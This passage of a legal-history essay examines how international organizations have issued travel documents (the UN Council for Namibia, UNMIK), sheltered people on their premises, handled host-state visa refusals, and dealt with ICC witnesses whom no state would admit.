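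The Council and Zambia each supplied what the other could not. The Council's booklet gave Namibians a document from a body that did not represent South Africa, and Zambia's entry in it showed foreign consulates where the holder could go afterwards. In 1945, a refugee committee's staff had proposed that national officials issue a booklet on an international organization's behalf, but governments rejected the proposal. The Council issued its booklet itself, after the host government had examined the applicant.

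Point 6 gave the Council some independence, because a refusal in Lusaka did not end an application. But the Council still needed a country that would take the holder. Similarly, the Red Cross issues a document only after a destination has agreed to admit the traveller. Unlike the Red Cross document, the Council's could be valid for repeated journeys over two years.

The agreement gave applicants few safeguards. They could not appeal if Zambia refused them on security grounds. Their applications might also go to the OAU and to Namibian political representatives, which was probably acceptable to most exiles but awkward for anyone who had fallen out with the leading movement.

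The Zambian agreement served as the basic working paper in talks with other governments, according to *U.N. Council for Namibia* (1970), a reprint of the agreements by the American Society of International Law. Nigeria's agreement, signed in April 1972, gave it more discretion than Zambia had. Nigeria could attach conditions to its approval or reject an application "without giving any reasons", whereas the Zambian agreement had set a presumption in favour of return.

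The Nigerian agreement was clearer in some ways. People applied through the Council, which sent successful applicants' documents to the Nigerian government to have the right of return entered, and then returned them. The agreement defined a right of return as a right to be admitted into Nigeria, which left less room for dispute on arrival. Either side could end the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it did not specify whether a right of return already entered in someone's document would remain valid.

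### How well did the documents work?

The Council issued its first two documents in Lusaka on 30 December 1970, to Namibians living in Zambia who had won scholarships in Europe. Zambia had written a two-year right of return in both documents. The Acting Commissioner reported this in a letter that Sen (1971) forwarded to the Security Council in *Letter dated 8 February 1971 from the President of the United Nations*. A European consulate considering the students' visa applications could see that Zambia would take them back after their studies.

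By the end of 1978 the Council had issued 789 documents, about a hundred a year, almost all through its Commissioner's office in Lusaka. More than 90 of the roughly 150 UN members had agreed to accept the documents. Seven countries had signed right-of-return agreements: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda, Zaire and Zambia.

The gap between 90 and seven resembles the one between recognition and return in the interwar agreements, but it is a little misleading here because a Namibian student in Lusaka needed only one country to promise return. Zambia's promise was more useful to that student than a similar one from Ethiopia, and a visa from the country offering the scholarship was more useful than either.

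The figures also do not show how often border officials turned holders away or how many visa applications failed. A government that wrote to the Secretary-General promised to recognize the documents, and the Council still depended on that government to tell its own officers. But the Council went on issuing documents for almost two decades, which it would hardly have done if they had regularly left people stranded.

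Some governments at first doubted that the Council needed to issue documents at all. In 1971 the Council reported that several had changed their minds, and that some had indicated that recognizing the document implied recognizing the Council itself. Each acceptance was therefore evidence of support that strengthened the Council's claim to represent Namibia, but any government that did not want to endorse the Council had a reason to refuse its documents.

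### Britain's refusal

In March 1970, before there were any Council travel documents to examine, a British minister named Foley answered "No" when an MP asked whether the government intended to recognize them. According to the UK Parliament record, he said the 1951 Refugee Convention and its 1967 Protocol already provided "an effective instrument" for South West African refugees who needed travel documents.

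This argument had some merit, since Convention travel documents normally carry a right of return and other parties to the Convention must recognize them. If every host country had applied the Convention fully, the Council's booklet would have added little for Namibians who qualified as refugees.

But the Convention helps only if the host country has joined it and is willing to issue the document. Uganda, which signed the Council's second agreement, did not join until 1976. The host country also issues a refugee document in its own name, whereas the Council wanted Namibians to have a document that identified them as people of a separate territory under UN administration.

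Foley did not address that claim in his answer. Britain had abstained when the Assembly ended South Africa's mandate, so it may also have wanted to avoid endorsing the Council. The minister gave only the practical reason, and it is hard to tell how much the political one mattered.

### The visa for Namibia

In 1972 the Council tested its authority over Namibia by granting an entry visa to the executive director of the American Committee on Africa, an American anti-colonial organization, who had asked for one. The Council wanted to find out whether South Africa would comply with the UN's decisions and the Court's opinion.

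South Africa did not comply, and the visa holder never reached the border. He reported that the airline's service manager, on instructions from the South African government, had stopped him from boarding the plane to Namibia. The following year, the director of another organization asked for a similar visa. The Council said the request had arrived too late to act on, but described it as evidence that more people accepted its authority.

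The visa arguably had a stronger legal basis than the travel documents. It concerned entry to Namibia, where the Council was supposed to be the government, and the Court had already ruled against South Africa. The travel documents concerned entry to countries where the Council had no authority, but they worked because those countries had agreed to accept them. The visa failed because South Africa, which controlled Namibia's border, had not agreed to accept it.

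The Council's attempt to protect Namibia's minerals met similar resistance. In 1974 it issued a decree cancelling any permission South Africa had given to explore for, extract or export the territory's natural resources. The General Assembly endorsed the decree, but foreign companies kept operating in Namibia. In July 1987 the Council's lawyers were still trying to enforce it. They sued the Dutch part of the uranium company Urenco and the Dutch government in The Hague to stop the company from filling orders based on Namibian uranium.

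The travel documents were among the more successful things the Council did as Namibia's absent government. This is unsurprising, because governments could accept an exile's document with little difficulty and still decide on each visa, while enforcing the decree would have required them to interfere with companies and contracts.

### The last years of the scheme

The Council continued to negotiate with governments after 1978. Botswana, which borders Namibia, had not been among the seven countries with right-of-return agreements, but it signed an agreement on the documents in August 1981, according to the title of the United Nations' *Text of the agreement between the Republic of Botswana and the United* (1983). A later United Nations survey reports that the Council continued to sign agreements on acceptance, issue travel documents and renew identity documents from about 1979 to 1984.

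From about 1985 to 1988, two offices handled the work, in Lusaka and in Gaborone, the capital of Botswana. They issued, renewed and cancelled documents, according to another United Nations survey. They also expanded their consular and social services for Namibians, taking on more of the ordinary work of an embassy.

Neither survey gives a running total, so the figure of 789 covers only the first eight years of the scheme. At that rate, the offices would have issued roughly another 1,100 documents by independence in March 1990, but the rate may well have changed, especially after the second office opened.

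The scheme was no longer needed after independence, because Namibia could then issue passports and readmit its own people. The UN's Legal Counsel had explained in the late 1970s that an independent Namibia would be free to decide whether to keep the treaties the Council had made on its behalf. Many holders could eventually exchange their temporary UN document for a passport, but people who need protection from a lawful and well-established government usually cannot expect their situation to end that way.

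### Kosovo, where the UN controlled the border

In June 1999, after NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the UN Security Council authorized an interim administration in Kosovo. The mission, UNMIK, passed laws, ran public services and kept a civil registry. Kosovo formally remained part of Yugoslavia, but the Yugoslav government no longer administered most of it. Many residents had lost their papers during the war, and Yugoslav or Serbian forces had taken papers from some who were fleeing.

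In a regulation of March 2000, the UN mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) provided for a travel document for people registered as habitual residents of Kosovo. People could register if they or a parent had been born in Kosovo, or if they had lived there continuously for at least five years. The rules also made allowance for people who fell short of five years because they had been forced to leave. Registration did not depend on nationality.

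Unlike the Council for Namibia, UNMIK ran the civil registry, so it could check an applicant's identity against its own records, and it controlled entry to Kosovo, so it could let the document's holder back in. It could meet four of the five needs: proof of identity, a travel document, a right of return and permission to live somewhere, at least inside Kosovo.

The Security Council's resolution did not mention travel documents or require member states to accept them, so each government outside Kosovo decided whether to accept the mission's documents, much as it would with any other issuer's.

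Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 and began issuing its own passports that summer. These replaced the UNMIK travel document for most purposes, but states that did not recognize Kosovo had a new reason to refuse its papers. A disputed state's passport can be harder to use in some countries than a UN document, even though the state has its own territory and nationals.

### Does an organization need territory to do this?

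The simplest explanation for these two schemes is that the UN was acting as a government. Governments issue travel documents to the people of their territory, and the UN had taken responsibility for Namibia and Kosovo. On this view, an organization that governs no territory has no similar basis for giving documents to a witness or a person who reports a treaty violation.

This explanation is partly right about the power to issue travel documents. The General Assembly had made the Council for Namibia responsible for administering the territory, so the Council did not need a long argument to show that helping Namibians travel was part of its job. UNMIK was in an even stronger position because the Security Council had created it. An organization that does not administer a territory would need some other express or implied power.

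Because the Council had authority over Namibia, it could also answer the objection from the 1920s that nobody should give papers to another state's nationals. South Africa could have raised that objection about Namibians, but most UN members believed that it no longer had any right to speak for them. An organization that gave a travel document to a French citizen without France's consent could not give the same answer.

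But the Council's authority over Namibia was not what made the documents usable, as the failure of the 1972 visa shows. It also gave no one a right of return, because holders were supposed to go back to Zambia, Nigeria or another host country, where the Council had no authority.

The form of the agreements supports this reading. The UN published them as agreements between Zambia or Nigeria and the "United Nations (United Nations Council for Namibia)", without naming Namibia as a party. The Legal Counsel said that the Council could make treaties on Namibia's behalf, so a lawyer could argue that it acted in both roles. But the UN also makes treaties unrelated to governing territory, such as agreements with countries that host its conferences.

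So an organization could copy most of the method by treaty. Its founding treaty would allow it to issue documents to a defined group of protected people, and member states would promise to recognize those documents. One or more host countries would then make a separate agreement to write a right of return into the documents and honour it. Little in the ten points agreed with Zambia would have to change, apart from the references to Namibians and Namibia's status.

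Persuading states to sign would be harder. Many governments were eager to show that they opposed South Africa's occupation of Namibia, and accepting the Council's document let them do so. Most host countries were committed to Namibian independence, and they already had Namibians living there. A government that accepts a document for someone who has embarrassed a powerful treaty member gets few such benefits and may damage its relations with that member.

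A host state might be more willing to take in protected witnesses or informants, because an organization might need places for only a few each year, whereas Zambia worried about bearing too much of the burden of a whole people in exile. A host could also agree privately to take a certain number, although other states would still need to know enough about the document to accept it.

A new agreement would also need to protect applicants better than the Zambian one did. Their names should not be sent to political representatives, and the host should have to give the organization its reasons for a refusal, even if it withholds them from the applicant. The two-year period, which Zambia could extend but did not promise to, is short for someone who may remain in danger for decades.

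Under Nigeria's agreement, a government could withdraw with twelve months' notice, perhaps while a holder was studying or working in another country. The treaty should therefore say that any right of return already written in a document stays valid until the holder has another country to go to.

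## Can an organization shelter people on its own premises?

An organization that governs no territory can still let a person in danger stay in its offices. The host state's police normally may not enter without its permission. But headquarters agreements usually oblige the organization to keep out anyone the host state wants to arrest, and someone who is safe inside may have no way to leave the country. In Kabul, a former Afghan president lived in a UN compound for more than four years, until the Taliban took him away and killed him. In South Sudan, armed groups several times attacked UN bases where civilians were sheltering, though most of the people inside survived.

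### Whose law applies inside?

Under the United Nations' (1947) agreement with the United States, the UN headquarters site in New York is inviolable. Without the Secretary-General's consent, American officers may not enter it on official duty, and nobody may serve court papers there.

Federal, state and local law still applies inside the UN headquarters, except where the headquarters agreement or the UN's general convention of 1946 provides otherwise, and American courts can try cases about what happens there. A theft in the lobby is a crime under New York law, but the police need permission to enter and investigate. The UN can expel a thief from the site but can detain one only if American law authorizes it.

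The UN may also make regulations for the site where its work requires them, and these override conflicting local law. If the United States objects, the UN's regulation stays in force until the two sides settle the dispute. Section 13 gives the UN the exclusive right to decide who enters the site and on what conditions people may "remain or reside there". So the UN could arguably let a witness live in the building. But it could not use a regulation to avoid its other obligations under the agreement, including one about fugitives.

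Austrian law applies at the Vienna seat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), much as American law applies at the UN headquarters in New York. This rule appears in the agency's agreement with Austria, printed in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). The preceding paragraph of the agreement sounds more generous because it recognizes the seat's "extraterritoriality", as if the building stood outside Austria.

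The word "extraterritoriality" comes from old arguments about embassies. The UN Secretary-General's *Question of Diplomatic Asylum* (1975) sets out their history. Ambassadors in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often sheltered fugitives, and lawyers wanted a theory that would make this acceptable to the local ruler. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius suggested treating an ambassador as if he were outside the country. Some ambassadors then raised their flags over whole districts of a city, which filled with criminals. Spain and the papacy persuaded most ambassadors to give up these districts in the late seventeenth century. But Louis XIV of France seized papal territory during a quarrel with the Pope over the districts, and France gave way only in 1693.

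Several nineteenth-century lawyers completely rejected the legal fiction that an embassy lies outside the host's territory. Today an embassy or a UN office is part of the host's territory, and inviolability only limits what the host's officials may do there.

### The promise not to become a refuge

Under section 9 of the New York agreement, the UN must prevent its headquarters "from becoming a refuge" for people who are avoiding arrest under American law, are wanted by the US government for extradition, or are trying to avoid being served with court papers.

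The UN can shelter someone without breaking section 9 if the American authorities have no wish to arrest or extradite her, as might be true of an engineer who has fled another country. But she would be just as safe from American police in a hotel across First Avenue. The building's protection from arrest would matter only if the authorities came for her, and the UN has promised not to shelter her in that case. That promise probably also applies to arrests by immigration officers, because the clause covers arrest under federal law generally.

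Section 9 leaves other immunities intact, so delegates, officials and experts keep theirs. Those immunities come from their status and apply whether or not they are in the building.

The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) both run inspections, so their agreements are the closest models for an inspectorate. The OPCW (1997) approved its agreement with the Netherlands forty years after the IAEA's, and the two are similar on most of these points:

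| | UN, New York | IAEA, Vienna | OPCW, The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| May local police enter? | Only if the Secretary-General consents | Only if the Director General consents | Only if the Director-General consents |
| Which law applies inside? | American, unless a UN regulation overrides it | Austrian, unless an IAEA regulation overrides it | Dutch, unless an OPCW regulation overrides it |
| May people avoiding arrest stay? | No | No | No |
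| Which outsiders can claim entry to the host country? | Several groups, including anyone the UN invites on official business | Several groups, including anyone the IAEA invites on official business, if it gives Austria the name first | Several groups, including experts, which covers anyone the OPCW asks to consult with it |

In an agreement printed in the Tractatenblad (2016), the Netherlands obtained a similar promise for the premises of the JIM, apparently the joint UN and OPCW body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria. The JIM had to accept the clause even though, as an investigative body, it presumably had more reason than most to worry about witnesses.

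Host governments have a good argument for this clause. Cornelius van Bynkershoek, an early critic of embassy asylum quoted in the United Nations report, argued that ambassadors have privileges so that they can do their work, which they can do perfectly well without hiding criminals. The argument seems even stronger against an organization, which has only the powers its purpose requires. An inspectorate could reply that protecting the people who talk to it is part of its job. That is a reason to negotiate an exception with a host, but it does not allow the organization to ignore a clause it has already signed.

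The clause requires the organization to prevent its premises from becoming a refuge, but does not specify whether the organization must hand a fugitive to the police or may simply tell them to leave. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar distinction in a dispute over an embassy.

### What the law on embassies adds

Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre led a Peruvian political party that the government blamed for a military rebellion in October 1948. In January 1949 he entered the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia declared him a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave the country safely. Peru refused, arguing that he was an ordinary criminal.

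In the Asylum case, decided on 20 November 1950, the Court held that Colombia could not bind Peru by deciding on its own that the offence of the man sheltering in its embassy was political, and that Peru did not have to let him leave. Someone in an embassy is still in the country that wants to prosecute them, so sheltering them there interferes with that country's authority and needs a specific legal basis. According to American Foreign Relations' *Diplomatic asylum*, the Court considered that such a right can come only from a treaty or from established practice between the two countries.

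When the Court returned to the case in June 1951, it held that the asylum should end but that Colombia had no duty to surrender Haya de la Torre. It left the two governments to work out how to end the asylum. He had been in the embassy for more than five years when Peru let him go to Mexico in April 1954.

Latin American governments agreed on clearer rules in Caracas that year. Under their convention, the state that grants asylum decides whether the offence is political, and the local state must normally give the person safe passage out of the country. Safe passage matters at least as much as the shelter, because without it the person can only wait.

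The United Nations report defines diplomatic asylum as asylum that a state grants outside its territory, so the rules on it do not cover organizations. The 1946 convention makes UN premises inviolable but does not mention asylum. It would be odd if the UN had a general right to grant asylum in its offices when states have no such right in their embassies. A UN office that takes in people fleeing a mob has a stronger legal position if it describes this as temporary refuge from danger. If it claims a right to keep someone from the local courts, it needs a treaty that grants that right.

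Governments have sometimes ignored an embassy's protection to seize people they wanted. In the 1840s a Danish diplomat in Madrid sheltered several Spanish politicians. One later became foreign minister and in 1848 ordered the authorities into the diplomat's house to seize political opponents. Such disputes continue. The Organization of American States' *Report on the meeting to reflect collectively on the inviolability of diplomatic* (2021) describes its April 2021 meeting on embassies and asylum. Three years later, Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and took away Jorge Glas, a former vice-president to whom Mexico had just granted asylum. Both countries had joined the Caracas convention. Ecuador argued that Glas was a convicted criminal and not a political refugee, which is much the same disagreement as in 1949.

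### Najibullah in Kabul, 1992 to 1996

In 1992, Mohammad Najibullah, the president of Afghanistan, agreed to resign under a UN peace plan. In the early hours of 16 April, UN staff drove him towards Kabul airport, where a plane was waiting to take him to India. Militiamen who controlled the airport turned the convoy back, and he took refuge in a UN compound in the city.

The rebel groups that took Kabul later that month would not let him leave the country. They did not storm the compound, although many of their members hated him for having run the secret police. UN envoys tried and failed to negotiate his departure. He lived in the compound for more than four years with his brother and a few aides.

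The Taliban captured Kabul on the night of 26 September 1996. They took Najibullah from the compound, killed him and his brother, and hung the bodies in public. The UN Security Council expressed its dismay. The compound's legal status had not changed, but the Taliban now controlled the city and did not respect it.

The shelter gave him four years that he might not otherwise have had. That left time to arrange a safe departure, but neither the UN nor any friendly government could make those who held the airport agree to one.

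### Civilians at UN bases in South Sudan

The UN had no force in Kabul that could defend the compound, but in South Sudan it had several thousand peacekeepers, whose orders included protecting civilians. When fighting broke out in the capital, Juba, on 15 December 2013, tens of thousands of people fled to UN bases within days, and the UN let them in. By 2015 more than 200,000 people were living at these bases, which the UN called protection of civilians sites.

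South Sudan's government had accepted that the UN's bases were inviolable, but it disliked the result because it suspected that some of the people sheltering there were rebels. In January 2014 UN staff in the town of Bor refused to let in the information minister's armed guards, and the president accused the UN of behaving like a rival government.

Armed groups broke into the bases several times. About 2,000 armed youths overran a small base at Akobo on 19 December 2013, killing two Indian peacekeepers and some of the civilians sheltering there. In April 2014, a mob attacked the base at Bor and killed about 50 people. At Malakal, in February 2016, attackers killed at least 30 people and burned down much of the camp. Witnesses said government soldiers took part.

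Most of the people at the bases survived these attacks, while gunmen outside were killing civilians of the same ethnic groups. The sites very likely saved thousands of lives, although nobody can know how many of those inside would otherwise have died.

The sites did less to help people lead normal lives. Women who went out to collect firewood risked rape, and people who left to look for work might not be able to return safely. In September 2020 the UN began turning the sites into ordinary camps for displaced people, under the government's responsibility. Many residents had spent almost seven years under UN protection and now came back under the authority of the state, which some of them had fled.

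### Leaving the building

In September 1999, well over a thousand people in East Timor fled to the UN compound in Dili when militias attacked supporters of independence. UN staff refused to abandon them, and the UN flew them to Darwin, Australia. Unlike Najibullah, they got out within days, because Indonesia, which controlled the airport, let them leave and Australia admitted them.

The 1947 agreement for New York allows for the possibility that the UN might want its own airport, though the UN never built one. The UN and the United States would first have had to agree on the rules for entering and leaving it, so even with its own airport the UN could not have brought someone into the country without American consent.

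An organization may also face legal consequences if it lets people in and then sends them away. In July 1995 thousands of people sought safety at the base of a Dutch UN battalion near Srebrenica, in Bosnia. The battalion later helped evacuate them, and Bosnian Serb forces separated out the men and killed them. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the soldiers had acted wrongly towards about 350 men inside the base by not offering them the choice to stay. It estimated that these men would have had a ten per cent chance of escaping had they stayed, and limited the Netherlands' liability to ten per cent of the damages.

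That judgment concerned the Dutch state, since the UN is immune from such lawsuits. It shows that a court may think shelter offers little protection when hostile troops surround the building. But even a ten per cent chance matters, and an organization that shelters people should decide in advance how it will respond if the local authorities demand that someone leave.

### Who lets staff live in the host country?

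The organization's own employees normally live outside its premises, and the host state lets them do so. The Vienna and Hague agreements exempt officials and their dependent relatives from immigration restrictions and from registering as foreigners. The Austrian or Dutch government, not the organization, issues each official a photo card that identifies the holder to all the local authorities. To get these cards, the IAEA and the OPCW must tell the government who works for them.

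In the United States, UN staff from abroad and their immediate families generally live on G-4 visas. The visa depends on the job, so a former employee normally has to leave or obtain another status. Some people who retire after at least 15 years in the country can apply for permanent residence. A reporter whom the UN hired as a form of protection would have to keep the job for a long time to qualify for permanent residence this way.

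Families depend on the job as well. The OPCW agreement gives work permits to officials' spouses and other relatives in the household only while the official works for the organization in the Netherlands. If a reporter loses the job, their spouse may lose the right to work at the same time.

The agreements of the two inspection agencies, the OPCW and the IAEA, are more useful to outsiders than the 1946 convention. The OPCW's definition of an "expert" includes anyone who consults with the organization "in any way, at its request", which could include an engineer whom inspectors ask to explain a plant's records. While doing this work in the Netherlands, experts are immune from arrest so far as their functions require, and they and their spouses are exempt from immigration restrictions. The 1946 convention does not give experts that exemption. The Dutch government can expel an expert only for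 abusing the right of residence. The foreign minister must approve the expulsion proceedings in consultation with the OPCW's Director-General, who may also appear on the expert's behalf. The IAEA's agreement has similar rules.

This is probably the best protection either agreement gives a reporter who is not on the staff, but it lasts only while the organization has a genuine use for the reporter's advice. The organization must also put the expert's name on a list for the government. People who already live in the host country get the least protection. OPCW experts who are Dutch citizens or permanent residents of the Netherlands have no immunity from arrest. In Austria, stateless residents, like citizens, receive most of the IAEA agreement's privileges only to the extent required by international law as Austria accepts it. A stateless scientist living in Vienna who reports a violation could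 therefore have less protection than a foreigner who flies in to report one.

### When the host state refuses a visa

An organization can invite someone to its headquarters, but that person must first cross the host state's border. Section 11 of the New York agreement forbids American authorities to obstruct travel by delegates, officials, experts, accredited journalists and "other persons invited" by the UN on official business. The United States must give them any visas they need free of charge and as quickly as possible, even if it has bad relations with their governments. It can restrict those visas to the headquarters and the surrounding area. Congress has acknowledged in the U.S. Code's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations* that the country accepted an obligation to let people on official UN business enter and leave.

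The main dispute is whether the United States can make an exception for its security. When Congress approved the headquarters agreement in 1947, it added that nothing in the agreement should weaken the country's right to protect its security. American officials have treated this as a reservation to the agreement. The UN rejected that view in papers collected as its *Status of Headquarters* (1953). It was willing to discuss restricted visas, but it argued that if the United States could invoke security to keep out people entitled to come, it could use the same reason to cancel any other right in the agreement.

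The UN's reading fits the text better, since section 13 sets out limited exceptions, such as for proof of status and health rules, and none for security. However, the United States controls the airports, so it can still stop people from entering in practice.

In November 1988 the US government refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the General Assembly, saying that he condoned and supported terrorism. The UN's Legal Counsel concluded that the United States was obliged to admit him. On 30 November the Assembly voted 151 to 2 to deplore the refusal. The United States still refused to admit him, so the Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December.

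Under section 21 of the agreement, unresolved disputes go to three arbitrators, but arbitration is slow and the United States has resisted it. Earlier in 1988 the US government had tried to close the PLO's observer mission in New York under a new anti-terrorism law. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in April that the United States had to go to arbitration. The mission stayed open because an American judge ruled in June that the law did not apply to it, and the government did not appeal.

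A similar dispute arose in 2025, when the State Department announced on 29 August that it was denying and revoking visas for officials of the PLO and the Palestinian Authority before the General Assembly's annual meeting. The decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 others, although staff of the Palestinian mission in New York received waivers. The Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, which he did on 25 September. The next day the State Department said it would revoke the visa of Gustavo Petro, the president of Colombia, after he told a crowd in New York that American soldiers should disobey President Trump. Petro had already attended the Assembly, but he would need a new visa to return.

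The Assembly heard Arafat by moving the debate and Abbas by video. An inspectorate could also take a reporter's evidence by video, but the reporter would still be in the country they feared. The treaty gives an invited engineer much the same claim to a visa as a president, but if the visa were refused, 145 governments would be unlikely to vote to help the engineer.

Austria accepted a more cooperative rule in its agreement with the IAEA. If Austria wants to take security precautions that affect the agreement, it must approach the agency and settle the measures "by mutual agreement". A new organization could ask its host for the same wording.

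## What happened to people whom international courts held and states would not admit?

Some international courts take people into custody and need a state to admit them when their case is over. States have sometimes refused. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague kept three Congolese witnesses in its detention centre for about three years after they had testified, while the court and the Netherlands disagreed about who was responsible for them. The UN tribunal for Rwanda housed men it had acquitted or released in Arusha, Tanzania, and one of them waited about 17 years for a country to take him. Niger admitted eight of these men but took away their identity papers within three weeks.

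### What allows an international court to hold someone?

An international court can hold a person only if its statute, the text that created it, gives it that power. The ICC's statute is a treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998. The UN Security Council adopted the statutes of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. These statutes allow detention for particular purposes, mainly to try a suspect or to hold a convicted person until a state takes over the sentence.

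The court also needs the agreement of the state where it sits, because its cells are on that state's territory and prisoners have to cross it to reach them. The Netherlands lets the ICC run a detention centre inside a Dutch prison in Scheveningen, a district of The Hague, and Dutch officers transport the detainees. Being held in the country for the court does not give detainees a Dutch residence permit.

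Under Article 93(7) of the Rome Statute, a state may temporarily transfer a prisoner to the ICC to testify if both the state and the prisoner agree. The prisoner stays in custody throughout, and the ICC must return them without delay once they have testified.

Custody becomes hard to justify once its purpose has ended, but the court may still have nowhere to send the person. Félicien Kabuga, a businessman accused of financing the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, had severe dementia, and in 2023 UN judges found him unfit to stand trial. Doctors thought a long journey would be too dangerous for him, and no nearby country would take him, according to AP's *Final case at UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda atrocities* (2026). He remained in UN detention until his death in May 2026, almost three years after the judges' decision.

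A safe house has a different legal basis, because people live there by consent. The organization may provide a room, money and some security, but it has no power to keep them there. In practice this freedom may be of little use, because a resident who has no papers and whom no country will admit can walk into town but cannot settle elsewhere. Consent also means less when the only alternative is a government the resident fears.

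### The witnesses who asked for asylum

In March 2011 the Congolese government temporarily transferred four prisoners to the ICC as defence witnesses. Bède Djokaba Lambi Longa testified at the trial of Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader. Floribert Ndjabu Ngabu, Sharif Manda Ndadza Dz'Na and Pierre-Célestin Mbodina Iribi testified at the joint trial of two other militia leaders, Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo.

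International Justice Monitor reported that these last three told the judges that Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, not the defendants, was responsible for the crimes. They were then supposed to go back to prison under Kabila's government. On 12 May 2011 they applied for asylum in the Netherlands, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *ICC witnesses returned to DRC after asylum request rejected*. Longa also applied.

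The Congolese authorities suspected the three witnesses of serious crimes in the east of the country in 2005. But their lawyers stated in Prakken d'Oliveira's *Detention of Congolese witnesses terminated by the ICC* (2014) that Congo had never formally charged the men. If so, the ICC was holding them on behalf of a state that had not properly explained why it wanted them held.

Article 93(7) seemed to require the ICC to return the witnesses immediately. In June 2011 the judges trying Katanga and Ngudjolo decided to wait, because otherwise the witnesses would lose their chance to have their asylum claims heard. But the judges reasoned that only a state with territory could really apply the rule against returning people to persecution. They also thought the ICC could not use its member states' duty to cooperate to make one of them admit a witness who relied on that rule. The Netherlands would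 therefore have to consider the claims, and the ICC would hold the witnesses in the meantime.

The judges were right that an organization cannot admit anyone to a country. But the rule against returning people to persecution also forbids handing them over, and an organization without territory can still obey that prohibition. *Undesirable and Unreturnable Individuals* argues that the ICC, as an international organization, is itself bound by the rule and should strengthen the role of its witness protection programme. If no state will take the person, though, obeying the rule can mean keeping them in a cell indefinitely.

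The judges in Lubanga's trial refused to revoke their order to return Longa to the DRC and confirmed that he must go back once he was well enough, according to International Justice Monitor's *Trial Chamber Confirms Order to send Witness to DRC*.

### What the Dutch and European courts decided

The Dutch government did not want the witnesses either. At first it argued that ordinary Dutch asylum law did not apply to people in ICC custody. A Dutch court rejected this argument in December 2011, so officials had to process the men's asylum claims under that law. The government still refused to take custody of the men from the ICC while their claims were pending.

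In September 2012 another Dutch court ruled that the Netherlands must let the three witnesses stay to seek asylum, as JURIST's *Netherlands court allows ICC witnesses to seek asylum* (2012) reported. For a short time, the ruling seemed to offer them a way out of ICC detention.

Longa had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he was being held unlawfully on Dutch soil and had no way to seek his release. That court can hear complaints only about the acts of states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither the ICC nor Congo has joined, so Longa had to show that the Netherlands was responsible.

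In *Djokaba Lambi Longa v. the Netherlands* (9 October 2012), the European Court of Human Rights dismissed Longa's complaint about his detention by the International Criminal Court (ICC) in the Netherlands. A state normally has to respect the rights of everyone on its territory, but the judges treated detention by an international court as an exception. The ICC was holding Longa under an arrangement with Congo, and the judges found that the Netherlands did not have to review whether that arrangement was lawful. They also noted that the ICC had its own powers to protect witnesses. The Netherlands was considering Longa's asylum claim, but this did not oblige it to take over his detention.

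This approach has a practical justification, because few states would trust the ICC with their prisoners if Dutch judges could release anyone from its detention centre. But the reasoning works well only if the detainee can get a proper review from the ICC, and the three remaining witnesses did not get one.

In December 2012 the Court of Appeal in The Hague followed the Strasbourg decision. It found that the three witnesses were outside Dutch jurisdiction under the European Convention and that the Netherlands did not have to take them over, according to the SHARES Project's *Witnesses in ICC Detention Centre not within the jurisdiction of the Netherlands* (2013).

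The witnesses, still in detention, went back to the ICC in February 2013 and asked for immediate release. By then the court had acquitted Ngudjolo, one of the men they had testified for. The witnesses argued that the ICC could free them because it had physical control of them. In October a majority of the judges refused, saying that Article 93(7) ruled this out because Congo had only transferred them temporarily. To decide whether they should be in prison at all, the ICC would have to examine the evidence against them in Congo, and the majority said that it was not a human rights court, as International Justice Monitor reported. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert dissented and would have released them.

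Later that month the Amsterdam District Court accepted that the witnesses risked an unfair trial in Congo, so the Netherlands could not send them there. But it did not give them refugee status, because the 1951 Refugee Convention excludes people when there are "serious reasons for considering" that they have committed grave crimes. That standard requires less proof than a conviction. SHARES Project's *The legal limbo continues* (2013) pointed out that the ruling might therefore leave them in the Netherlands without a clear legal status, and that it was still uncertain whether anyone would release them.

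### The return to Congo

On 20 January 2014 a majority of the ICC's Appeals Chamber ordered the court's Registrar to return the witnesses to Congo, but first to consult the Netherlands and give it a chance to take whatever steps it thought the asylum claims required. The judges accepted that the order might put the Netherlands in conflict with its own obligations, but considered that a problem for the Netherlands to solve, according to International Justice Monitor's *Appeals Chamber Majority Orders Witnesses back to DRC* (2014). The ICC kept a duty to watch over the witnesses' safety. The Registrar had to report back and consult the Congolese authorities if the protective measures no longer seemed adequate.

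The ICC held the men until 4 June, when it handed them to the Dutch authorities, although their lawyers had announced that the judges had ended the detention with immediate effect. The Netherlands then reportedly detained them at Schiphol airport. One of the men had previously gone on hunger strike, according to Amnesty International (2023).

Human Rights Watch urged the Dutch government to obtain safeguards from Congo before returning the men. Failing that, it suggested that the Netherlands investigate and prosecute them under laws that let Dutch courts try war crimes committed abroad. This was sensible because it would have dealt with the alleged crimes without sending the suspects back to a government they had accused. But a Dutch prosecutor would have needed enough evidence for a trial, and the men might have remained in the Netherlands after being acquitted or serving a sentence.

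The highest Dutch court for asylum cases upheld the rejection of their claims at the end of June, and the Netherlands flew the three to Congo in early July. Their legal cases had lasted more than three years, and several courts had divided up the responsibility as follows:

| Question | Who answered it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the ICC return the three witnesses at once? | ICC trial judges, 2011 | No, the Netherlands first had to have a chance to consider their asylum claims |
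| Did Dutch asylum law apply to them? | A Dutch court, 2011 | Yes |
| Did the Netherlands have to review Longa's detention? | European Court of Human Rights, 2012 | No |
| Did the Netherlands have to take the three over from the ICC? | Court of Appeal in The Hague, 2012 | No |
| Could the ICC free them because it had them in its cells? | ICC trial judges, 2013 | No, it had to return them to Congo's custody |
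| Who had to stop their return if it would be unlawful? | ICC appeals judges, 2014 | The Netherlands |

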